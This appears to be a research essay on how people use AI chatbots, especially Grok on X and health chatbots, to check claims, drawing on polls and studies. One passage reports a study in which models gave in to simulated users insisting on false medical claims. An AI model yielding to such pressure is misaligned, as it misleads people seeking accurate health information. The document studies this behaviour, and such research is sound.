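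Pew's figure covers only claims about the elections and Verasight's covers only politics, so neither includes claims about health. About 6% is a reasonable estimate for one narrow subject in one season, and the share of Americans who have ever checked any kind of claim with a chatbot must be higher. The two polls agree more closely on what users do. In Verasight's poll, more than half of the people who use chatbots for politics use them to check things, and in Pew's, about seven in ten of those who use them for elections do.

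### AI answers that people did not ask for

All the figures so far depend on people knowing and remembering that they used AI. Someone who types "Tylenol autism" into Google and reads the AI summary has received an AI verdict, but if a pollster asks how she checked the claim, she will probably say she used a search engine. People who read a @grok reply that somebody else requested probably won't report using AI either.

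Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults came across AI summaries at least sometimes in August 2026, including 59% who saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Another 9% weren't sure how often they saw them. Eddy cautions that the increase may be because summaries have become more common, people have become better at noticing them, or both.

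In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only 2% of respondents said they had used Google's Gemini for news in the past week, although that answer was meant to include AI Overviews. The Institute suspected that many people didn't realise AI was involved in their search results. YouGov's *Three key findings from the 2025 Digital News Report* also warns that the figures for chatbots could be too low because many people don't always know when they are using generative AI.

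The checking question has this problem too. The Institute offered "the summary of information at the top of the search page" as an answer, but only in a follow-up question to people who had already chosen a search engine. It asked them which type of source they would mostly be looking for, and people can read a summary without looking for one. A person who went to Google hoping to find a government website and stopped at the AI summary would appear in the results as relying on search and official sources.

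A third of respondents named a search engine. If half of them end up reading an AI summary when they check something, that would be 16 or 17 people in every 100, compared with the 9 who named a chatbot. The half is only a guess, and the two groups would overlap somewhat because people could choose both. But even a much lower guess would add a lot to the 9%.

Pew's 77% can't simply replace the 9%, because it includes people who were looking for a recipe or a train time and people who scrolled straight past the summary. Google also shows a row of news reports instead of an AI Overview on some news searches, particularly when a story is still breaking. Someone checking an hour-old rumour may therefore see no summary, while someone checking an old claim about vaccines probably will.

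Self-reports can also be too high. The Reuters Institute notes that people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check things, because responsible people are supposed to check. The same wish to look responsible might lead people to name a newspaper and not mention ChatGPT, which would make reported AI use too low. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer could change as asking a chatbot comes to seem more ordinary.

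### Adding a chatbot or giving something up

Growth in AI checking doesn't show that people have stopped checking in other ways. If 10 out of 100 people say they check claims with a chatbot one year and 20 say so the next, the 10 newcomers may have added a chatbot to the sources they already used, replaced a newspaper or fact-checking site with one, or never checked claims before. The increase is the same in all three cases, but fact-checkers lose readers only if people stop using them.

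Young people seem to have mostly added chatbots to what they already used. Adults under 35 name trusted news, search engines and fact-checking sites almost as often as older people do, and official sources slightly more often. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who wrote the chapter on checking, said in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* that one could plausibly have expected young people to name news outlets much less often, since they have weaker ties to particular news brands. Adding up the percentages for all nine kinds of source the Institute lists gives an average of about 2.2 named per person among under-35s and 2.0 among everyone else.

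This evidence is only indirect. It compares young and older people at one point in time, so it can't show whether the young people relied more on newspapers before they had chatbots. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly or record what they do when they doubt a claim.

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many respondents said they used AI answers in search as a first pass and then checked them against non-AI sources, especially on health or politics. This also fits the idea that people use AI in addition to other sources. However, respondents may somewhat overstate how often they check, because checking makes them look careful.

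A gradual shift would be especially hard to see in surveys like these. Someone who used to visit a fact-checking site ten times a year might now visit it once and ask ChatGPT the other nine times. If a survey asked where she usually goes to check things, she could still name both.

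## Which claims people ask AI to check

The surveys show roughly how many people check claims with AI, but not which claims they check. To learn that, researchers have to read people's questions, which they can do on X because requests to @grok are public. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* that no major social network let people ask for a fact-check until X introduced requests for Community Notes, so researchers could hardly observe what the public wanted checked.

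Three studies supply most of the evidence. Renault and colleagues tried to count every English-language request in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity, a rival assistant that also has a bot on X, to check a post. Bobek and colleagues took a random sample of exchanges with Grok in all languages and sorted them by purpose. Wack and Warren searched for requests containing phrases such as "is this true" and examined the posts in question. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, is useful for comparison because it covers later months than Bobek's study.

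| Study | Material | Period | Share that were requests to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | 1,555,275 English-language checking requests to Grok and Perplexity | February–September 2025 | 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots |
| Bobek and colleagues | 169,137 exchanges with Grok | March–May 2025 | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | 41,735 exchanges with Grok | August–November 2025 | 21.7% |
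| Wack and Warren | 47,899 checking requests to Grok | January–February 2026 | All of them, by design |

### Counting the requests

Renault's total number of requests differs between versions of the paper. It was almost 1.4 million in an early draft, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception, and 1,671,841 in the February 2026 version. The table uses the figure from the latest version, dated September 2026 and now titled *Fact-checking using AI*, as Wack and Warren cite it. The 7.6% comes from the earlier versions.

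By the latest count, people sent the two bots about 6,400 checking requests a day in English. Wack and Warren's material suggests that demand has held up since. They drew a 10% sample, so their 47,899 requests stand for about 479,000 over two months, or roughly 8,100 a day, even though they searched for only four phrases. The two methods are too different to measure growth, but these numbers don't look like a novelty wearing off, which was a possibility that Bobek and colleagues had raised about their own early data. By March 2026, tens of thousands of X users were asking Grok for a check every day, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

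The share of requests that are checks is harder to estimate, with figures ranging from one in thirteen to one in five. They differ partly because the researchers defined checks differently. Bobek and colleagues had a language model assign each request a single purpose, and their "verification" category included requests for evidence or sources. Mei and colleagues let a request belong to several categories, so the same question could count as both a search for information and a fact-check. Renault and colleagues counted only requests in English, while about half of the posts that call on Grok are in other languages. If their 7.6% is a share of interactions in all languages, the true figure could be about twice as high, close to Bobek and colleagues' estimate.

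By any of these counts, most people who use Grok want something other than a fact-check. In Bobek's sample, 36.6% of requests were for general information, such as who is in a picture or where a surname comes from. Another 12.5% were attempts to debate, and 9.9% were jokes.

Bobek's study probably overestimates the share of users who called on Grok only once, which it put at 76.8%. The researchers saw only a sample of the exchanges, so a user who appears in it once may have called on Grok many more times. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, which suggests that the 169,137 exchanges in Bobek's sample, collected over twelve weeks, were a small fraction of the total. If a sample includes one exchange in twenty, someone who has asked Grok ten questions will most likely appear in it once or not at all.

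Verification makes up 15% of requests from users who appear more than once, compared with 20.2% from those who appear only once, and the repeat users debate much more. So the typical person who asks Grok to check something may be an occasional user who came across a doubtful post.

### Who asks, and about whose posts

People who ask Grok for a check are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are much more likely to be Democrats. Renault and colleagues read this as a sign that attitudes towards particular AI models are becoming polarised. They may be right, since many Democrats dislike Grok's owner, Elon Musk. But some of the difference could come from how people find the bots. Grok is part of X, so its users may resemble the people who post there, whereas a user has to know that Perplexity's bot exists before tagging it.

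Supporters of both parties ask more often about posts written by Republicans. Both bots also rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowd raters did in earlier studies, so people may be questioning these posts more because they are more often wrong. Another possible explanation is that Republicans held the presidency and Congress throughout the period, and people tend to question whoever is making the news.

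Requests for Community Notes on X show the opposite partisan pattern from requests to Grok. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites a finding that people who request notes disproportionately pick posts by Democrats, while the volunteers who write them more often pick posts by Republicans. *Request a Note* suggests that each group may be applying its own partisan judgement. Requests for notes may differ from requests to Grok because people who request a note want a public label on a post and have probably already decided that it is misleading, whereas people who ask Grok might still be unsure.

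### Mostly war and politics

Renault and colleagues found that requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren give a more detailed breakdown. For most of their analysis, they excluded replies and posts that were no longer available, which left 29,294 posts. They assigned each post a topic by keyword. The third column of this table excludes posts that matched no keyword, and the last column gives Grok's verdict, counting only posts it rated true or false.

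| Topic | Posts | Share of posts with a topic | Judged true by Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and geopolitics | 4,530 | 26% | 50.8% |
| Politics and government | 4,378 | 25% | 52.0% |
| Economy and business | 2,327 | 14% | 57.7% |
| Crime, law and safety | 1,608 | 9% | 53.2% |
| Sports | 1,116 | 6% | 55.0% |
| Technology and AI | 1,075 | 6% | 55.5% |
| Health and medicine | 723 | 4% | 49.6% |
| Religion and identity | 668 | 4% | 49.4% |
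| Entertainment and culture | 441 | 3% | 50.2% |
| Science, climate and environment | 322 | 2% | 58.3% |
| Other or unclear | 12,106 | – | 49.3% |

War and politics make up half of the posts with a topic, while health and science together make up 6%.

However, the method undercounts health and science. For each topic, the program checks a post against two lists of words. When topics tie, it picks the one nearer the top of the researchers' list of topics, where war comes first and politics second. A post that said "Trump says Tylenol causes autism" would match one politics list ("Trump") and one health list ("autism"), so it would go into the table as politics. Some of the words are also poor guides to a topic. "Million" counts towards the economy, even in a post about a million refugees. And 41% of the posts matched no keyword, so the real proportions could be rather different.

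Bobek and colleagues used a language model to label topics, allowing several per exchange, and found health in 8.7% of exchanges and science in 21.8%. Their figures cover every kind of request, including jokes and general questions, so they can't replace the table, but they suggest that a less crude method would find more science. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 182,707 public threads. The ten most common topics include vaccine safety, Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and relations between Turks and Kurds.

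People who ask about a post usually want to know whether a stated fact is correct. In Wack and Warren's sample, 89.8% of the requests that Grok answered were of this kind. Only 4.6% were about whether someone had really said the words attributed to them, and 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. The 5% figure is almost certainly too low. Wack and Warren searched for "is this true", "is this correct" and two spellings of "fact-check this", but not for "is this real", which is how many people would ask about a picture.

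These labels don't show how old a claim is, and the benefit and harm views differ on that point. Bobek and colleagues found that people typically asked for a check about six hours after the post went up, but a six-hour-old post can repeat a rumour from this morning or a vaccine myth from the 1990s. Politics includes claims about last night's speech as well as claims about who won the 2020 election. Many of the claims are probably new, given the large share about war and politics, but the table doesn't show what proportion.

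### True as often as false

Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. That share varies little by subject, as the last column of the table shows. It also varies little by popularity, falling from 54.9% in the fifth of posts with the fewest likes to 49.1% in the fifth with the most. Wack and Warren conclude that when people doubt a post enough to ask about it, the post is about as likely to be accurate as inaccurate.

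Professional fact-checkers publish a very different mix of verdicts. Wack and Warren examined about 118,000 claims that 39 fact-checking organisations had checked since 1995, and found that only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Fact-checkers choose their claims, and a false claim makes a more useful article. One of the organisations, Wisconsin Watch, instead answers its readers' questions yes or no, and 73.7% of its verdicts were "true". It is a single small newsroom, but its results suggest that the public's questions differ from the ones fact-checkers pick, and that the even split on X isn't due only to Grok.

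The split matters because doubting a true claim can also do harm, as when a pregnant woman doesn't believe that an untreated fever can hurt her baby. If half of all doubts are about true claims, a service that only exposes falsehoods doesn't address that half. Wack and Warren cite Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. The split also means that a test of chatbots consisting only of false claims covers about half of what people on X ask them to do.

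People can be good at singling out false posts even if many of the posts they question are true. Suppose a user sees 900 true posts and 100 false ones, and questions 50 of each. Half of the questioned posts are true, but the user was nine times as likely to question a false post as a true one. Judging how well people direct their doubts requires knowing how many of the posts they see are true. Wack and Warren studied only posts that somebody questioned, so their results can't show whether people doubt at random.

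People who ask about a claim do not necessarily disbelieve it. Some who type "is this true?" under a post probably believe it and want to be sure before they share it. Wack and Warren did not observe what anyone believed before or after Grok's answer.

### Grok as the measure of truth

A more basic weakness is that "true" here means that Grok rated the post true. Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on only 57.9% of the posts in one of Renault's comparisons, although the fact-checkers agreed with one another hardly more often. Grok would also produce an even split if it chose between "true" and "false" at random, whatever the posts contained.

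Wack and Warren therefore gave Perplexity's search-based model 600 of the requests, 200 for each of Grok's verdicts of true, false and mixed, and had it judge the posts without seeing Grok's answers. Among the posts it could settle, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, well above what would be expected by chance.

These rates also make it possible to recalculate the split with Perplexity as the judge. This calculation counts requests and not posts. On that basis 46.9% of Grok's verdicts were "true", less than the 51.4% for posts, because false posts attract more requests each. Perplexity would confirm 84.2% of those verdicts, and would also call true the 20.2% of Grok's "false" verdicts with which it disagreed:

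0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202 = 0.395 + 0.107 = 0.502

The result is 50.2%, with a range of about 46% to 54% for sampling error. The even split remains because Grok's mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel out, even though Perplexity's answers contradict nearly one in five of the individual verdicts.

Agreement between the two models is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Both search the web, and if they rely on the same wrong article, they will agree and both be wrong, as Wack and Warren acknowledge. For posts with a picture or video, Perplexity received only a note that one was attached, so it couldn't judge whether it was genuine. A panel of human fact-checkers checking a few hundred of the posts would be a better test.

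The split also leaves out the difficult cases. Of the posts Grok answered questions about, it rated 40% true and 37.9% false, gave mixed answers on 20%, and declined to judge about 2%. Wack and Warren used the language model Claude to sort the answers into these groups, which took some judgement. In a sample of 100 replies, Claude agreed with each of two human coders 74% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether an answer was mixed. When Claude and a human coder both classed a reply as a clear verdict, they agreed on what the verdict was at least 96% of the time.

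"About half" is a safe summary for posts with a clear verdict, but the evidence isn't precise enough to support a decimal place. In September 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults to guess how often Grok answers "true" to such requests, and the median guess was also about half, between 45% and 54%.

### Jokes and point-scoring

Some people type "@grok is this true?" as a joke or to mock the person who posted. Claude read each request in Wack and Warren's full set together with the post above it, and classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

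The figure is only about 14% in the smaller set that they used for their main results, where 31,696 of the 36,675 requests counted as sincere. The full set included about 5,800 requests about posts that had since disappeared. A bare "is this true?" is nearly impossible to interpret without the post, and Claude may have put many of these requests in the category for everything it couldn't classify. If so, the figure of a quarter is an overestimate. Other researchers found even smaller shares, though they measured different things. Renault and colleagues excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous, and Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of requests as humour, including some that asked Grok to write jokes.

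Leaving out the insincere requests raises the share of posts judged true slightly, from 51.4% to 53.2%. This excludes posts that nobody had sincerely questioned, fewer than four in ten of which Grok had judged true. The increase makes sense because people tend to mock dubious posts.

Many requests fall between sincere and insincere. Someone in the middle of an argument may sincerely want a verdict but also want it to favor their side. Mei and colleagues found that 18.9% of exchanges involved a user looking for support for their own side, nearly as many as involved a fact-check. These requests often opened with a phrase like "isn't it the case that". When the researchers sorted the exchanges by Grok's role, it was backing one side in 19.4% of them and deciding what was true in 11.2%. One user used factual questions to build a case rather than check a claim, repeatedly asking for the names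 of ten more anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19.

Migliarini and colleagues go further, arguing that users rarely ask neutral factual questions and mostly call on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political disputes. In one of their examples, a user asks which of three Nigerian politicians Grok would vote for based on competence and credibility. That question contains no claim for a fact-checker to check. Such disputes are probably less common than their collection suggests, since they excluded the shortest threads, and Bobek's and Mei's samples both contain many plain requests for information. But checking is clearly hard to separate from arguing. In another thread, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a preservative used in some vaccines, then whether people have a form of mercury in their bodies, and finally whether the US Centers for Disease Control and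 Prevention is a reliable source. A researcher classifying this thread could reasonably call it curiosity, checking or a gradual attempt to build an argument.

### How far X stands for private chats

Most people who use AI assistants do so in private, and researchers disagree about how closely requests on X resemble private ones. Bobek and colleagues think that putting an assistant into a social network "does not fundamentally alter" what people use it for. They compare their results with earlier research on private use, including *How people use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, and find questions and checks similarly prominent in both. Mei and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier studies of how people use language models and concluded nearly the opposite. In their account, people in private chats mostly want help with work, writing or personal problems, whereas people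 on X also use the assistant to settle disputes or support one side, and they argue with it.

Both can be right, because people ask questions everywhere and the audience in a public thread gives them an additional reason to ask. But neither comparison can show how often people check claims in private, because studies of private conversations usually sort them by task, with no category for checking. "Is it true that Tylenol causes autism?" would be counted under a category such as health or information-seeking, together with questions about dosage and side effects.

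*WildClaims* (2025) uses 3,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT. The researchers extracted 121,905 factual claims, about 40 per conversation. They estimated that 18% to 51% of the conversations contained at least one claim that needed checking, depending on the method, or 32% to 76% with less cautious methods. Many of these claims came up while the user was doing something else, such as asking for help with a story or an edit.

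That count measures claims that somebody ought to check, not people asking for a check. In a way it describes the opposite situation, in which a user with no particular claim in mind receives dozens of new ones. To measure private checking, researchers would have to go through the same logs and mark the messages in which a user brings a claim from elsewhere and asks whether it is true. They shouldn't rely on WildChat alone, since its conversations are with old models, but the same method would work on newer logs.

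For now, researchers can only guess at the differences between X and private chats from how the two work. On X, the claim is usually a recent post by somebody else, and four out of five calls to Grok are replies in an existing thread. ChatGPT users have to type or paste the claim in, which makes it easier to ask about something a relative said at dinner or a doctor said that morning. People have little reason to mock a claim without an audience, so private requests are probably more sincere. The users differ as well. More than three-quarters of those who call on Grok have posted on X at least 1,000 times.

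Public and private requests probably differ most in their subjects. War and politics lead on X partly because people post about them there. Health makes up only a small part of the public record, but it may come up more often in private, since someone like a pregnant woman with a fever has good reasons not to ask about it in front of strangers.

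## Health and science questions

Health is a small part of what people ask Grok about in public, but many people ask chatbots about it in private. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used a chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. In a second KFF poll in May, 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024, and 31% used social media for it that often. Only 8% of Americans told Pew in October that they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections.

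KFF's figures of 32% asking in a year and 29% asking every month would mean that nearly everyone who asks does so monthly, which is hard to believe. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, and use may have grown between them. The questions also differed. The first was about people's own physical or mental health, while the May questionnaire asked how often people use AI to find "health information and advice", which could include a question about a child or a news story.

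Doctors and search engines remain much more common sources. In the first poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine, where many will have seen an AI summary.

Younger adults ask chatbots about health the most. Of those under 30, 36% had asked about physical health and 28% about mental health. Uninsured people were about twice as likely as insured people to ask about mental health (30% against 14%), but no more likely to ask about physical health. Monthly use in the May poll varied little with income or education. Education also made little difference to who would check news with a chatbot.

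### Speed, cost and access

KFF found that wanting a fast answer was a major reason for 65% of people who ask chatbots about health. It also found that 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with a doctor. For 36%, a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately, which helps explain why so few health questions turn up on X.

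Some people use chatbots because they have trouble seeing a doctor. About one in five users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see one, and about as many said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Lack of access mattered to 38% of users under 30 but only 6% of those aged 50 and over. In a Gallup poll that PBS reported, roughly two in ten had no time to make an appointment, had felt dismissed by a doctor before, or were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Without a chatbot, many of these people would probably search the web or go without advice.

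In KFF's poll, 58% of people who asked a chatbot about their physical health said they later saw a doctor or other professional, compared with 42% of those who asked about their mental health. About 12% of all adults asked about a physical problem and didn't see a professional afterwards. Some of them didn't need to, for example because the chatbot correctly told them a cold would pass. KFF didn't ask what the chatbot had advised, so the poll doesn't show how many should have seen someone.

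Polls differ on whether most users trust AI health information. In KFF's first poll, 69% of those who had asked AI about physical health trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. In Gallup's poll, only about a third of recent users strongly or somewhat trusted the accuracy of AI health information. The two polls offered different answer choices, so the level of trust they report depends partly on how the question was asked.

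In May, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from a chatbot, including 69% of monthly users. In 2024, 56% were not confident, but KFF was then asking about chatbot information in general, so the two results are hard to compare. The confidence of regular users matters because few people can judge the quality of a medical answer. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople, most of them young Europeans, rated chatbots' answers to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate. The lay group was too small to settle anything, but the result gives a reason to doubt that satisfied users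 have received good answers.

### Advice and claims in one figure

None of these percentages measures how many people check claims. KFF asked about information and advice together, and its list of uses had no option for finding out whether a claim is true. The most common uses mostly concerned the user's own health. Looking up symptoms or conditions came first (27% of adults), followed by understanding test results or a diagnosis (19%), comparing treatments (19%) and deciding whether to see a doctor (16%).

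Those answers probably include some checks, but the share of people who check health claims with AI could be higher than 32%, because the question was about people's own health. For example, a grandfather who asks ChatGPT whether the measles vaccine causes autism has checked a health claim, but he could truthfully tell KFF that he hasn't used AI for his own health.

Pew's categories also have no clear place for checking a health claim. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), 20% of chatbot users told Pew they had used one for medical advice, and 20% for diet and fitness information. A question about whether seed oils are poisonous could go under either heading or neither.

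In May, KFF asked about verification, but only among people who get health information from social media. Of these, 36% said they usually checked what they had seen with a doctor, 35% with another online source such as WebMD, and 21% with a government health website. A chatbot might count as another online source, though KFF didn't list it separately. KFF's summary links these low figures to the confidence of both social media and AI users, but the figures don't measure how often people verify a chatbot's answer.

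The distinction also matters for accuracy. The question of whether vaccines cause autism has the same answer for everyone, but the right answer about a user's own headache depends on details they may not think to mention.

### Contested health claims

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five topics where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (HealthDay, 2026). Two experts rated the 250 answers and judged 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic.

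TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* reports that Grok did worst, with 58% of its answers problematic, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. With 50 questions each, that is 29, 26 and 25 answers, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The chatbots refused only two questions, and none reliably produced an accurate list of references. They did best on vaccines and cancer.

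These results don't mean that half of all health checks go wrong. BMJ Group, the study's publisher, says the questions resemble common searches for information. But Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the team had used an adversarial approach, meant to strain the models. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* quotes two of the questions. "Does 5G cause cancer?" is a plain check. "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" assumes that raw milk is healthy, and a good answer has to reject that assumption before discussing the amount.

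The chatbots did better on closed questions, which ask for a yes, a no or a short answer, than on open ones. A person who asks "is it true that Tylenol causes autism?" is more likely to get an accurate answer than one who asks which painkillers cause autism, because the second question prompts the chatbot to produce a list. Most people who check a claim ask a closed question, so the error rate for checks was probably below the overall 49.6%, and lower still for vaccines. The chatbots tested are nearly two years old, so the study is better evidence of which questions lead to errors than of how often current assistants make them.

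A user can also push a model towards a false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested this with simulated users who insisted on incorrect medical claims. The users posed as physicians, nurses, medical students or laypeople, and cited no source, one invented source or several. The study also varied when the user brought up the evidence and whether the model had verified information to consult. Models spent more of their reasoning on evaluating the invented evidence when it came after their first answer than when it was part of the opening question. People who check a claim usually include it and any source cited for it in their first message, so models may scrutinise that source less, although more reasoning doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

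### Vaccine myths among people who use AI

In KFF's May poll of 2,480 adults, people who often used AI for health advice were more likely to believe some vaccine myths, the opposite of what one might expect if chatbots usually correct them. Among those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% said it was probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. Frequent AI users were also more likely to believe that mRNA vaccines, the type behind some COVID-19 vaccines, can change a person's DNA. The gap on MMR was wider for social media, where 37% of weekly users and 16% of people who never used it for health believed the claim.

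The link between AI use and belief in health myths remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. This rules out simple explanations, such as young people both using more AI and believing more myths, but it doesn't show that chatbots spread the myths. People who already doubt official advice may prefer to ask a chatbot, and many weekly AI users probably also get health information from social media.

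Differences in access to a trusted doctor may also explain some of the gap. Adults without a health care provider they trust were nearly twice as likely as others to believe that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus (46% compared with 24%). KFF's first poll showed that some people ask chatbots because they can't get to a doctor, but KFF doesn't list having a trusted provider among its controls for the AI result.

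Suppose, though, that chatbots did cause the whole difference on MMR. Weekly users are 20% of adults and the gap is 15 points, so belief in the population would rise by about:

0.20 × 15 = 3 points

KFF saw no notable change in views of the MMR claim between 2023 and 2026, while monthly use of AI for health grew quickly. This fits the view that chatbots have changed little, but the trend could easily hide an effect of 3 points in either direction, which is no larger than the poll's margin of error.

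Beliefs about other myths have moved in different directions. The share of adults who call it definitely false that mRNA vaccines alter DNA has risen from 24% in April 2025 to 31%, while the share who say this of the claim about COVID-19 vaccine deaths has fallen from 47% in June 2023 to 39%. Chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause of both changes. For each of the four myths in the poll, at least half of adults answered "probably true" or "probably false". These people have room to change their minds, so the quality of a check could matter most for them.

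Researchers have to assign some people to use a chatbot and others not to in order to find out how chatbots affect such beliefs. The best-known health experiment of this kind tested medical decisions, not beliefs about public claims.

### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot helps ordinary people work out what is wrong with them and what to do about it. The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

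Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a patient who has to decide whether and how to get care. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, using a five-point scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

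The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. An answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

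The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without any participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

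On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In each of the three groups that used them, at most 34.5% of participants' answers included one. These participants chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, with or without a chatbot.

The control group, who looked the problem up in their usual way, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, their odds would be 0.5. The control group's odds would then be 0.88, which is a success rate of about 47%. The chatbot users therefore understood the problem less well than the control group, but made equally good decisions about what to do.

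### Where the answers got lost

The models did well on their own partly because the test gave them a complete description, written by doctors, and required them to name only one condition from a list. They were much worse at judging urgency, which they got right 56.3% of the time, so a participant who followed a model's advice perfectly would still often have chosen the wrong level of care.

Much of the rest went wrong between the user and the model. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the model had the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information that a doctor would have asked for. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

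Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned, naming one in at most about 35 of the 69 cases where one came up. The models typically suggested about two conditions, and 34.0% of their suggestions were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants finally listed. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

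The models were also inconsistent, and Bean said that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the headache, which in the scenario came from bleeding around the brain. In exchanges printed in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o told a user who wrote of suddenly having "the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck, to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider an over-the-counter painkiller.

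The experiment's design made some limits hard to avoid. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms they didn't have, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search also works well. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

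The experiment's results also don't transfer directly to checking claims. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism has given the model everything it needs in one sentence and doesn't have to choose among several diagnoses, so both of the experiment's main failures should be rarer. The need to test people and chatbots together still applies, because a model's score on its own was a poor predictor of how its users would do.

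Simulated patients and medical exam questions were both poor substitutes for testing the models with people. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, 60.7% of its final answers named a relevant condition, a far higher share than among the human participants. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients also differed from those that were hard for people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its human users got the matching scenario right.

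### Newer models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published what they describe as the product's first independent safety evaluation. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that the chatbot was right in 93% of routine cases and 76.9% of urgent ones, but only 35.2% of non-urgent cases, where it often recommended unnecessary care. In 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed.

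OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Girish Nadkarni, the evaluation's senior author, told the same outlet that "the need for these tools is real", because many people have limited access to care.

The 51.6% rests on very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that only four of the 60 basic cases were clear emergencies, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The Mount Sinai team ran each of the four in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and gender, and ChatGPT Health rated 33 of the 64 versions as less urgent than they were. The test also differed from an ordinary chat because the instructions required the model to answer with a letter from A to D, use only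 the information in the message and ask no questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 basic cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not through ChatGPT Health itself. They compared the exam format with messages rewritten to sound like a patient. These are the results for the four emergencies:

| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original exam format | 17% |
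| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Patient's wording, answer in the model's own words | 50% |

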